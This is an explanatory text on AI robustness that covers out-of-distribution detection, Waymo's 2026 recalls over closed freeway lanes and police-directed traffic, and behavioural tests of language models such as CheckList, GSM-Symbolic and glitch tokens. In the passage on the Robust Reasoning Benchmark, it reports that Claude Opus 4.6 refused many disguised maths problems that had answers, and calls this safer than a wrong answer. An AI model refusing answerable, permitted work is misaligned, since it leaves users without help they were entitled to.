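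A detector in use also needs a threshold. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested 14 classifiers with detectors based on top probability, energy and two similar measures. They set the threshold so that 95% of familiar pictures passed. On average, more than 60% of the unfamiliar pictures also passed.

Suppose an app with such a detector receives 10,000 pictures, of which 100 are unfamiliar. It would flag at most about 40 of those, along with 495 familiar ones. If a person reviewed the flagged pictures, more than nine in ten would be familiar, and the reviewer would never see most of the unfamiliar ones.

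Researchers call an unfamiliar picture "near" if it resembles the training data and "far" if it doesn't. For a classifier of dog breeds, a wolf is near and a QR code is far. Near pictures tend to be harder to detect as unfamiliar. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, so it never needed to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. They then showed it dogs. A detector that measured how far each picture's internal features were from those of the training pictures had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

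Images very different from the training data can still be hard to detect. Detectors that used the scores of classifiers trained on ImageNet did no better than chance on close-up pictures of striped textures.

Shortcuts also make unfamiliar pictures harder to detect. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) reports that detectors did much worse when backgrounds and labels were more strongly linked in the training data. The hardest pictures to detect had a familiar background without the object. If a classifier has learned that grass means "cow", it may treat an empty field as a very typical cow.

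### Whether detectors answer the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues think that better formulas won't solve this. A detector should estimate whether a picture comes from a different distribution, but top probability and energy measure how strongly the classifier favours its known labels, and feature-based detectors measure whether the picture's features are unusual. Both kinds of detector can therefore misjudge familiar and unfamiliar pictures alike. For example, an ordinary ImageNet photograph of a desk may show several objects the classifier has labels for, so the classifier is unsure which to name even though the picture is familiar. When the researchers compared such photographs with pictures from new categories, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

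They also tested how well a detector could do in principle using a classifier's features. They trained a simple detector on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, which gave it information a real detector wouldn't have. It still couldn't completely separate the hardest groups. They call the remaining error irreducible for any detector that uses those features. That claim is too strong, because their detector could only draw a flat boundary between the groups, and a more flexible one might do better.

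The paper considers several possible remedies:

- **Larger models.** These do help. But for one of the largest image models available, trained on web-scale data, the remaining error on near cases was still over 5%, and practical detectors did worse than that.
- **Training on unrelated pictures.** Developers can train a classifier to be unsure about a collection of other images. This improved the detection of most new categories, but it cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered pictures of the familiar ones.
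- **Several classifiers.** A detector can flag pictures on which a group of classifiers disagrees. Li, Lu and colleagues object that with enough training data the classifiers would all agree, although unfamiliar pictures would still exist.
- **An extra label for "anything else".** The researchers trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but often not hamsters and mice.

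The objection to groups of classifiers is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers varied only the final layer of a network in the experiment that supports it. Whole networks can agree on all the familiar data and still differ on unfamiliar data, as the stars and moons example showed, and adding more familiar data wouldn't necessarily change that.

Another option is to model the familiar pictures and flag any picture to which the model assigns a low probability. Li, Lu and colleagues use a one-dimensional example to show why even a perfect model may not give the best detector. In their example, familiar numbers come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones from a normal distribution with mean 2, both with variance 1. Under a perfect model of the familiar numbers, −2 and 2 are equally improbable, and flagging improbable numbers gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Treating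 larger numbers as more suspicious raises the AUROC to 0.92, but a developer would have to know in advance that the unfamiliar numbers tend to be large.

A detector that catches 40% of unfamiliar pictures is still better than none if checking the false alarms takes little effort, and Li, Lu and colleagues accept that training on many categories generally improves detection. They argue more convincingly that developers must decide what a classifier should do with unusual pictures. It should usually recognise a blurred cat as a cat, so flagging every blurred picture would be a nuisance. But it should abstain when a picture shows something outside its list of labels, because no label would be right.

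An extra label could work well for the restaurant assistant, because QR codes look similar and its developer can predict that diners will photograph them. It would be less useful to the developer of a self-driving car, who knows that unfamiliar scenes will occur but not what most of them will look like.

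## Robotaxis in roadworks, floods, smoke and police-directed traffic

A photo app can return no result when it can't identify a picture, but a robotaxi that meets an unfamiliar scene on a freeway is already moving, and stopping in a live lane can cause a crash. In 2026 Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States, issued two recalls because its vehicles had driven into closed freeway lanes. The second came about five months after the first, although Waymo had updated the software in between. Over the same period, the company reported far fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers have.

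### From sensors to steering

An automated driving system usually works in three stages, which it repeats many times a second. In perception, it combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds, and places them on a detailed stored map. In prediction, it estimates where each road user might go over the next few seconds. In planning, it compares possible paths and picks the one that scores best on safety, traffic rules and progress. Some developers merge these stages into one large neural network, but considering them separately still helps to locate a fault.

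Roadworks are difficult for every stage of a robotaxi's software. Perception has to identify the cones and also interpret their arrangement, because a row of cones marks a closed lane, while a single cone that has fallen off a truck is only an obstacle. The stored map may still show the closed lane as open. Workers beside the lane may move differently from pedestrians on a pavement.

The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions a developer has designed a vehicle to drive in, such as certain districts, road types, speeds and weather. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) describes Waymo's vehicles as level 4, which means they drive without human intervention within such limits. Unusual inputs still occur within these limits. For example, a domain that includes dry freeways at night also includes a freeway where a road crew closed a lane ten minutes ago, unless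 the developer has a way to keep vehicles away from it.

When a vehicle can't resolve a situation, it can ask a remote operator for advice. This works better at low speed, as Andrew Hawkins, transportation editor of The Verge, explained in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026). At 70 miles per hour, a car would travel more than 60 metres during a two-second delay.

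### Thirteen drives into closed work zones

In the US, "recall" is the legal term for the repair of a safety defect, even if the repair is an over-the-air software update. The manufacturer describes the defect in a report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted on 17 June, covers the 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a human driver.

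The form lists 13 entries into freeway construction zones. One on 11 April and five on 19 April were in Phoenix, where vehicles drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned roadworks. Waymo then restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the vehicles detected and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a lane closure and into lanes with active construction.

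Twelve of the 13 entries therefore happened on two days. Robotaxis with the same software may all make the same mistake at the same roadworks, whereas human drivers mostly make separate ones. In the NATS failure, the backup flight plan system similarly stopped on the same plan as the primary.

The construction zones weren't necessarily hard to see. Elliot Slade was a passenger in a Waymo that drove through one in May. He said that there were construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and that the car sped up (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

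Waymo's form lists two possible causes, which could both have occurred. The system failed to recognise the construction zone (a perception fault), or it gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards (a planning fault). A simplified planner with invented numbers shows the difference. It gives every path a score and takes the path with the lowest. Staying behind a slow lorry scores 30. Moving into the next lane scores the estimated chance that the lane is closed, multiplied by a penalty for driving in a closed lane.

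| Case | Estimated chance of closure | Penalty | Cost of entering | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct behaviour | 90% | 100 | 90 | Stay |
| Zone not recognised | 10% | 100 | 10 | Enter |
| Hazards wrongly ranked | 90% | 20 | 18 | Enter |

Better perception would not help in the last case, because even if the system were certain that the lane was closed, entering would carry a penalty of 20, still less than 30. An observer on the roadside couldn't tell the two faults apart, and the form doesn't record how many of the 13 entries each one caused.

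Waymo's repair addressed both. According to the amended form it sent to NHTSA on 2 July, the new software recognises freeway construction zones better, gives them more appropriate priority over other hazards, and reduces speed when the vehicle may be in one. The last change helps even when the system isn't sure that it is in a construction zone. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned roadworks better and allow more remote assistance inside them. It began updating vehicles on 16 June, returned to freeways from 25 June and finished the updates by 29 June.

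### Back on the freeway

Waymo vehicles entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more times on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The company reported no collisions or injuries from any of the 11 entries.

As a further precaution, Waymo "updated the approved operating scope" on 6 November to reduce its vehicles' exposure to closed lanes, according to a machine-translated Reuters report, Boursorama's *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*. This means it narrowed the operational design domain. The last three incidents came three days later, when three vehicles drove into lanes that a road crew had closed with cones.

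California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless vehicles from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV cited two incidents, which the Associated Press dates to 5 and 6 November in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, published in The Straits Times. In the first, three vehicles entered a construction zone on US 101. In the second, a vehicle tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway. Waymo says three vehicles entered closed lanes on 9 November, and it is unclear from the reports whether this was a separate incident or the 5 November one with a different date.

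The second incident involved a "traffic break". Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that police cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass, usually to clear the road ahead for debris removal or an accident. Hogan found his first one confusing, but he slowed down because he could tell that he shouldn't overtake a police car swerving with its lights on. A traffic break has no cones or signs, and a map can't show it in advance. The road beyond the police cars is also empty, which could lead a planner that favours clear lanes to pass them.

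Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips nationwide. It had allowed them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On 19 November it filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. At the end of the month, its vehicles were still staying off freeways while it worked on a permanent remedy for the closed-lane problem.

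The other recall concerned intersections where a person directs traffic. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes the 8 May crash that led to it. A Waymo stopped when an officer signalled it to, but crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer from the vehicle's sensors. The intersection looked clear, so the Waymo moved forward and collided with another vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

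The vehicle recognised and obeyed the officer's signal at first, but failed later, when the officer was out of view and the instruction still applied. A test that checked whether the system recognised "stop" in pictures of officers would have missed this, because the mistake depended on the order of events. Waymo completed a software update for the problem on 6 November, six months after the crash.

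### Whether a repair carries over

Waymo vehicles had already had trouble with moving off too soon after stopping for school buses. In most of the US, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo vehicles that stopped or began to stop for such a bus, then went on before the bus had turned off its lights or folded in its stop arm. Waymo updated the software in November 2025, but the update did not prevent the crash at the officer's intersection six months later, where the vehicle again ended a correct stop too early.

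The update may not have solved the original problem. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded at least five more violations after it. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had failed, and most of the violations under review took place after Waymo said the repair was in place, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Those later violations are weaker evidence of failure than they seem, because nearly a year had passed, the fleet had grown, and people were watching for violations. To tell whether the rate had fallen, investigators would need to know how many buses the vehicles met before and after the update.

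Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reports that an empty Waymo drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio, Texas, during extreme weather on 20 April 2026. Waymo recalled about 3,800 vehicles the next month. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a vehicle on a faster road might detect a lane that was possibly too flooded to cross and slow down without stopping. An out-of-distribution detector of the kind tested on image classifiers would have added little, because the system had already detected the problem but responded inadequately.

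As a temporary measure, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. According to NHTSA, every affected vehicle had these changes by 20 April. But in May, the company had to pause service in Texas and Georgia because vehicles were entering flooded streets.

The closed lanes provide the most evidence on whether repairs carry over to new situations. Waymo took measures after the ramp closures in April, and a month later its vehicles drove between cones. It repaired that problem in June, and by October vehicles were entering closed lanes again. The simplest explanation is that each repair covered the situations that had prompted it but not enough of their variants. A human driver can recognise a closed lane from a sign, a row of cones or a police car moving oddly, but a driving system may have to be trained or programmed to handle each of these cues separately, as the QR network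 needed enough examples of each mask.

This explanation isn't proven. There were 13 entries in the 38 days to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days to 9 November, but these counts can't show whether vehicles became better at avoiding closures, because Waymo's freeway driving changed over the year, with suspensions in spring and an expanded service area from August. The repair could have prevented most entries and left a few. The entries on 9 November also involved cones, like those in May, so some may have been repeats of the same situation rather than variants of it. Waymo's change on 6 November affected where vehicles could drive, so the entries three days later show only that the new limits had gaps.

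Even if a repair works in the original situation, that isn't enough to justify a return to the road. The California DMV noted that the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over those in May. The DMV now wants evidence that the vehicles can handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations before it lifts the ban.

### Smoke and a power cut

A smaller recall, of 105 vehicles from Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox, concerned driving in smoke. Smoke can scatter a lidar's laser light and hide objects from cameras, so a car may mistake smoke it could safely drive through for an obstacle, or miss a solid object behind it. It would be dangerous to brake for every cloud of exhaust in traffic or to drive into thick smoke at full speed.

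In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city, and many Waymo vehicles stopped in the streets. Waymo later said that its vehicles could treat unlit signals as four-way stops, and had passed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the vehicles sometimes sent a request for a remote operator to confirm that this was safe, and there were so many requests at once that a backlog formed.

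If 1,000 vehicles each request help once an hour and each request takes 30 seconds, about eight operators are busy on average. If they request it every four minutes, that rises to 125. Handing a case to a person is a good form of abstention as long as cases arrive independently, but a power cut makes the same input common across the fleet within minutes.

### Fewer crashes per mile

Waymo bases its case for safety on its crash rate. In late 2025, it reported 80% fewer crashes causing any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 91% fewer causing a serious injury. For pedestrians, CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* gives the company's figure as 92% fewer injury crashes. These results covered about 127 million driverless miles driven up to September 2025. By September 2026, the company claimed 95% fewer serious crashes.

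Researchers calculate such figures by dividing crashes by miles driven and comparing the result with a human rate for the same areas, estimated from police records and traffic data. People often don't report minor crashes, while robotaxi companies have to report even these, so researchers must adjust the human rate upwards. Serious crashes need less adjustment but are rare, which makes their rate uncertain. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars. Including them is reasonable when estimating the effect of replacing typical traffic with robotaxis, but a lower crash rate than that average doesn't show that the software drives better than a sober, careful person in a new car.

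Insurance claims offer a partial check because they don't depend on police reports. Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, worked with Waymo to compare Waymo's claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those expected of human drivers. Waymo had nine property damage claims, compared with an expected 78, and two bodily injury claims, compared with an expected 26. If 26 were the true expectation and claims were independent, the probability of two or fewer would be about one in 500 million, so luck is not a plausible explanation. A mistake in the human benchmark could still exaggerate the difference, and the study wasn't fully independent because Waymo took part in it.

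According to the Los Angeles Times' analysis of federal records in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. The number of crashes involving its vehicles in Los Angeles tripled in a year because many more were on the road. The falling rate shows improvement over time, but it doesn't by itself show how the vehicles compare with human drivers.

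Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways only in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. The insurance study and the 91% figure cited earlier therefore describe driving almost entirely on ordinary streets, and they don't establish how safe the vehicles are at freeway speed.

Even a comparison that included freeways could look excellent while the vehicles kept entering closed lanes. None of the 11 entries in October and November led to a collision, so they added nothing to the crash count. And if such failures did cause crashes, the average would barely change. Suppose human drivers have 0.2 serious crashes per million miles everywhere, and a robotaxi has 0.02 on ordinary roads but 2 in work zones, ten times the human rate. If work zones make up 0.1% of its miles, its overall rate is

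0.999 × 0.02 + 0.001 × 2 ≈ 0.022

This is 89% below the human rate, compared with 90% if the work zones were no worse than other roads. Passengers would have good reason to prefer the robotaxi, though road workers could reasonably want it kept out of their work zones.

We don't know how dangerous the real vehicles are in work zones. People also drive into closed lanes, and the recall forms don't record how many closures Waymo vehicles passed correctly. The ban could do some harm if passengers switch to human drivers who are more likely to crash. But a crew behind a line of cones depends on every approaching vehicle staying out, and a fault in shared software can send several through on the same night. After 11 entries in 40 days and a repair that had already fallen short, the DMV's decision to stop driverless freeway trips until it saw better evidence seems reasonable, given the small number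 of miles at stake.

### Rehearsing rare scenes

Developers keep catalogues of test scenarios because they can't wait for a fleet to encounter every unusual scene. An entry might begin as a sentence, such as "cones close the left lane while a lorry brakes in the right lane". Engineers then replace the sentence with ranges, for example 5 to 25 metres between cones and 40 to 70 miles per hour for the vehicle, and pick exact values from those ranges for each test. Some entries come from crash records and traffic rules, and others from scenes that vehicles recorded on the road.

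A simulator can run thousands of these tests without endangering anyone. The simplest simulators replay a recorded drive with the new software in control. The replay becomes unrealistic once the software does something the original vehicle didn't, because a recorded lorry won't brake or swerve in response. More advanced simulators make other road users react, but then the result depends on how realistic their reactions are. Many tests also skip the sensors and give the planner a finished list of objects. These tests can show that the planner ranks hazards wrongly, but not that the software fails to recognise cones.

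The test oracle is fairly simple to write for a closed lane, since a program can check whether the vehicle crossed the line of cones. It is harder to write for a traffic break or a flooded road, where the right response depends on what the police intend or how deep the water is.

After a failure, a developer will naturally add that scene to the catalogue and adjust the software until it passes. The developer should also keep some variants out of the repair process, to test whether the repair carries over to them. For the May entries, these could include barrels instead of cones, a gap where a truck has knocked over several cones, or a police car blocking the lane. If the software passed the scenes used for the repair but failed many of the others, the developer would find out before the vehicles returned to the freeway. Even so, a catalogue contains only variants that somebody has thought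 of or recorded, and a team that had never considered a traffic break would be unlikely to simulate one.

Restricting where vehicles drive reduces some of the remaining risk. Road authorities announce many closures in advance, so an operator can route vehicles around them, but this fails when a crew starts early or closes a different lane. A ban on all freeway driving is much easier to enforce because it doesn't depend on knowing where the closures are. The ban makes some trips longer and more expensive, and vehicles still encounter roadworks, floods and police officers on ordinary streets, where the crash of 8 May happened.

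## Behavioural tests for language models: checklists, altered problems and rare tokens

A simulator can easily check whether a robotaxi crossed a line of cones, but many language tasks have no test oracle that is as easy to use. If a company uses a model to judge the mood of a million customer messages, somebody has to read and label a large sample of them to measure the model's accuracy. Testers can avoid much of that work by changing an input in a known way and comparing the model's answers before and after the change.

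### Testing a relation between two answers

Software engineers call this method *metamorphic testing*. The tester chooses a relation that must hold between the correct answers to two inputs, then checks whether the system's answers satisfy it. For example, a tester might ask the restaurant assistant for the cheapest dish on a long menu without knowing the answer. Listing the same dishes in a different order shouldn't change the answer, and adding a one-cent soup should change it to the soup. If the assistant names the risotto when the menu is in one order and the lasagne when it is in another, at least one answer is wrong.

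The tester can calculate a minimum error rate from such results without labelling anything. If a share f of the pairs breaks the relation, each of those pairs contains at least one wrong answer, so at least f/2 of all the answers are wrong. For example, if 20% of pairs disagree, at least 10% of the answers are wrong. The results give no upper limit on the error rate, because an assistant that always names the risotto gives the same answer for every order and passes.

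The relation also has to be true. If the risotto and the lasagne cost the same, both answers are right and the test raises a false alarm.

### CheckList

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied this idea to language models with a method and software tool called CheckList. The tester fills in a grid whose rows are capabilities, such as handling negation, names or the order of events. The columns are three types of test:

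- A **minimum functionality test** is a set of simple inputs with known answers. A template can generate hundreds of them, such as "I didn't love the food" and "I can't say I like the service".
- An **invariance test** changes the input in a way that should leave the output unchanged, such as replacing one city with another.
- A **directional expectation test** changes the input in a way that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Adding "You are lame." to a message shouldn't make it more positive.

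Invariance and directional tests are metamorphic, so they work on unlabelled text. In November 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues tested services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that label text as positive, negative or neutral. They wrote the sentences for the functionality tests and altered real tweets to airlines for the other two types. Some of the failure rates were:

| Test | Type | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
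|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short sentences with a clearly positive or negative adjective | Functionality | 4.0% | 15.0% | 2.8% |
| "The food is not poor." | Functionality | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | Functionality | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% |
| Two neighbouring letters swapped | Invariance | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% |
| Place names replaced | Invariance | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
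| Negative phrase added | Directional | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |

Google's 20.8% failure rate on place names means at least 10.4% of its labels for those tweets were wrong. The paper's table shows a selection of tests with high failure rates, so it is a poor guide to how often the services failed on ordinary messages.

A standard test can miss these faults. Two research models trained on film reviews were 91.5% and 93.9% accurate on standard test sentences that contained a negation, but the first failed on 84.8% of sentences like the one about the awful plane. Film reviews probably contain enough other clues that a model can often get the mood right without handling the negation.

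The grid also exposed a shortcut in a model that answers questions about a short text. Given "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who is a doctor, it wrongly picked the man 89.1% of the time. When the researchers swapped the male and female names, it was wrong only 3.2% of the time.

CheckList also helped people find faults. A Microsoft team that had already tested its sentiment service extensively spent about five hours with the method, thought up roughly 30 tests and discovered many faults it hadn't known about. In a controlled study, 18 people had two hours each to test a model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. The averages per person were:

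| Help given | Tests written | Examples per test | Faults worth fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 7 | 2.2 |
| List of capabilities | 10.2 | 5 | 5.5 |
| List and templates | 13.5 | 198 | 6.2 |

Most of the gain came from the list of things to try. Adding templates multiplied the number of examples by about 40, but each person found on average less than one extra fault, and with six people in each group that difference could be chance. The list may therefore be the most useful part of the method, because it prompts testers to try things they might not think of, such as negation.

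### New names, new numbers and an irrelevant clause

GSM8K is a popular collection of school maths problems, so widely available that models may have seen its questions and answers in training. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of its problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. Suppose somebody picks x kiwis on Friday, y on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. The total is 3x + y, so a program can generate any number of versions with their answers. Changing only the name is an invariance test, and when the numbers change, the formula serves as the oracle.

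The researchers generated 50 versions of each problem and tested 25 models. In another set of problems, they added a clause that seems relevant but shouldn't affect the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis, then 58, then double the first number, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B subtracted five and answered 185.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
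|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0% | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |

Changing only the names made less difference than changing the numbers. Adding the extra clause hurt performance far more, and showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem without the clause often didn't help. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were reproducing solution steps from their training data and weren't capable of genuine logical reasoning.

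### How much of the drop was chance

Critics first questioned the smaller drops, those caused by new names and numbers. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a statistical re-analysis, points out that scores on sets of 100 problems vary by chance. If a model answers each problem correctly with probability p, independently of the others, the standard deviation of its score is

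√(p(1 − p) / 100)

For Gemma 2 9B, with p = 0.791, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points. The model's scores had a standard deviation of only 3.0 points, so chance would more than explain the variation between the 50 sets, which Mirzadeh and colleagues had called noteworthy.

The score on the 100 original problems is just as uncertain. Allowing for that, the re-analysis found that only 3 of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did significantly better. Two of these four results may be due to a copying error. In the original paper, Gemma 7B and its instruction-tuned variant have the same score and standard deviation on the new versions, and the two Llama 3 8B models also match each other. One model in each pair accounts for one of the four results.

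The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers. One original problem involved 62 toys, but its template allowed only totals between 100 and 500. According to ICLR Blogposts, arithmetic slips caused by the larger numbers in that template would lower Phi-3.5-mini's score by an estimated 4.5 points, compared with a total drop of 5.9 points across all the templates.

Arithmetic errors seem to explain less of the drop for Gemma 2 9B. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the equations in its answers and found 98.9% of them correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. If a problem takes four calculations, the chance of getting all four right falls from 95.7% to 93.4%, which accounts for about 2 points of the 7.9-point drop.

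In a later edition of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that their results would not be significant under the critics' assumptions, but rejected those assumptions. They argued that a student who understands a problem should solve it every time, whatever the name in it. This is a reasonable standard for changes of name, and it makes individual pairs matter more than average scores. If ten answers change from right to wrong and ten others change from wrong to right, the average stays the same even though the model has failed 20 invariance tests. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) counts failures by pair, but includes only changes from right to wrong. It uses 677 problems with either a new name or a reworded number, such as "5 dollars" for "$5".

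In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the open models with a method that accounts for some problems being harder than others. Eight models individually showed a significant change, compared with about one expected by chance. Allowing for larger numbers removed the effect in four of the eight. For two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, they found no better explanation than patterns learned in training. The evidence supports the original claim for a few small models, but not for language models in general.

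These objections don't apply to the irrelevant clause. Długosz and colleagues left it out of their study, and in the ICLR Blogposts analysis, all 25 models did significantly worse with the clause.

### Altered problems in 2026

The supposedly irrelevant clauses may not always have been irrelevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a rerun with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, hadn't released its problems with added clauses, so the rerun used new clauses that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for 945 problems. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each clause could reasonably affect the answer, and judged only 117 of them to be irrelevant.

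On the unfiltered problems, the drop was about as large as in 2024. On the 117 problems that passed the filter, it was at most 2 points and not statistically significant for any model. One rejected clause, in a problem about prices, was "though last month they were on sale for €12 each". One clause that passed described a discount for buying 50 or more items when the customer was buying fewer.

GPT-4o was the same version Apple had tested, so better training can't explain why its drop disappeared. Many of the unfiltered clauses must have been ambiguous, like the menu with two cheapest dishes. When a model adjusts its answer for an ambiguous clause, the result may reflect a reasonable interpretation of the question. In practice, the best reply would state the assumption or include a clarifying question.

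However, some mistakes from 2024 can't be blamed on ambiguity. In one problem, Liam buys school supplies that cost $291 at current prices. Models had to work out what he should pay now, and were also told that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90.

The filter probably removed some of the most misleading clauses, so the rerun mainly shows that models can ignore the obviously irrelevant ones. A second model, used as the judge, would have kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, but the drops were not significant with its selection either. The test's 117 problems are too few to rule out a drop of a few points. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn that the usual error bars are too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. If a model gets every item right, for example, the usual error bar has zero width, however short the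 test.

Changing only the names and numbers in a problem now makes little difference to at least one commercial model. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points on 1,000 altered problems when it reasoned in words, and that 1.8% of problems went from right to wrong. Having the model write and run code instead didn't make it more robust.

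Models still differ in how well they handle stranger alterations. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) altered the text of competition maths problems in 13 ways, such as spelling every word backwards, writing the problem in a zigzag or alternating its words with those of another problem. They left the maths unchanged and told the model how to undo each alteration, which a person could do with pen and paper.

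GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro performed well. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to answer many of the disguised problems. This counts as a failure because the problems had answers, but it is safer than giving a confident wrong number. The five open models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average, and at least one failed completely on some disguises. Some of those losses may come from the length limit, since Golikov and colleagues counted any answer that reached it as wrong.

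Researchers are still looking for the cause of the older failure, in which an irrelevant clause leads a model to a wrong answer. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (September 2026) examines which parts of the model are responsible.

### Words that training barely touched

Backward spelling is hard for a language model partly because the model receives text as tokens, not letters. The developer chooses the list of possible tokens, called the vocabulary, before training the model. A common method starts with single characters, then repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text and adds the result to the vocabulary, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. In English text, "t" and "h" soon merge into "th", and later steps produce "the". GPT-2 and GPT-3 each had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

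If the sample contains an odd string thousands of times, that string can become its own token. The developer may then train the model on different text, or remove the pages where the string appeared. The token stays in the vocabulary but hardly ever appears in the training text.

A likely example is " davidjl", which begins with a space. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison noted that GPT-4, when asked to repeat it, wrote "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". The string may come from the name of a Reddit user, davidjl123, who had made 163,477 posts in a forum where people count upwards together.

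The model has a vector for each token, and training adjusts the vector when the token appears in the input. If the token never appears, its vector stays close to its random starting value and carries no information about the token's letters. An invented name would probably cause less trouble, because the tokenizer would split it into familiar pieces.

The model also uses a vector for each token when it predicts what comes next. Call this vector u, and let h be the vector that represents the text so far. The model gives the token a probability p that grows with the product h·u. In the simplest form of training, with step size η, each step changes u by

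+η(1 − p)h if the token does come next

−ηp·h if it doesn't

If a token never occurs in the training data, training only makes it less likely, so the model can hardly write it even when a user asks. Training changes the vectors of all such tokens in similar ways, so they tend to end up close together.

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) found these tokens while studying GPT-2 and GPT-3, and named their post, *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, after one of the strangest. Some of the tokens led the models to insult the user, and many made GPT-3 give different answers to the same prompt, even at a setting that should always produce the same answer. *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023) explains that the pair first noticed the tokens because the tokens' vectors were closest to the average for the whole vocabulary. ChatGPT stopped responding to the tokens in this way on about 14 February 2023, but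 other OpenAI models continued to do so.

The fault depends on the vocabulary. A commenter on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* observed that models with a different tokenizer, the one from GPT-NeoX, didn't seem to have such tokens in the same way.

Land and Bartolo developed a systematic search for faulty tokens in *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024). They first check the tokenizer for tokens that ordinary text can't produce. They then use the model's weights to rank the others, for example by how close a token's output vector is to those of tokens known to be unused. A token can have an unusual vector and still work, so they finally check whether the most suspicious ones are faulty by asking the model to repeat them.

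GPT-4's trouble with " davidjl" shows that the problem outlasted GPT-3, but these findings from 2023 and 2024 don't establish whether the leading models of 2026 still have such tokens. The problem can still arise when a developer builds the vocabulary from one collection of text and trains the model on another. If a company keeps the weights private but publishes the vocabulary, outsiders can't use the weights to rank tokens, but they can still test every token by asking the model to repeat it.

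### A test set for an assistant that reads QR codes

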